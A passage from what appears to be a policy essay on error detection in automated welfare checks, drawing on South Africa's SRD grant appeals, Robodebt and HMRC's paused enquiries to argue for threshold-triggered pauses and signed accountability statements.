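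Some warning systems cannot detect wrong data. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports that the South African applicants described a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate in appeals as a "massive red flag". The appeals repeated the same flawed checks, so they would have confirmed most refusals whether or not they were right, though an official could have read the 99% rate as proof that they were. A cluster of blocks by caseworkers is better evidence because it draws on what they learn from outside the data.

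Robodebt suggests that the warning should also trigger action. An agency could set a threshold in advance and pause the use of any field that crosses it, unless a named official signs a statement explaining why its use should continue. The official might sign without good reason, but would find it harder to say later that nobody had raised the problem. For a rule that may be unlawful, the statement should include independent legal advice.

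A pause can be expensive, and the official should weigh that cost too. HMRC stopped new enquiries for about four months and still expects its long-term savings to be broadly unchanged. It restarted with 50 enquiries a week, had a separate team check every case, and moved to 100 a week in late April. HMRC later wrote to the Treasury Committee that the trial phase had ended and the checks were now part of its normal work, under controls. In South Africa, however, a pause could mean paying many more people every month, with little chance of recovering the money if the checks later proved sound.
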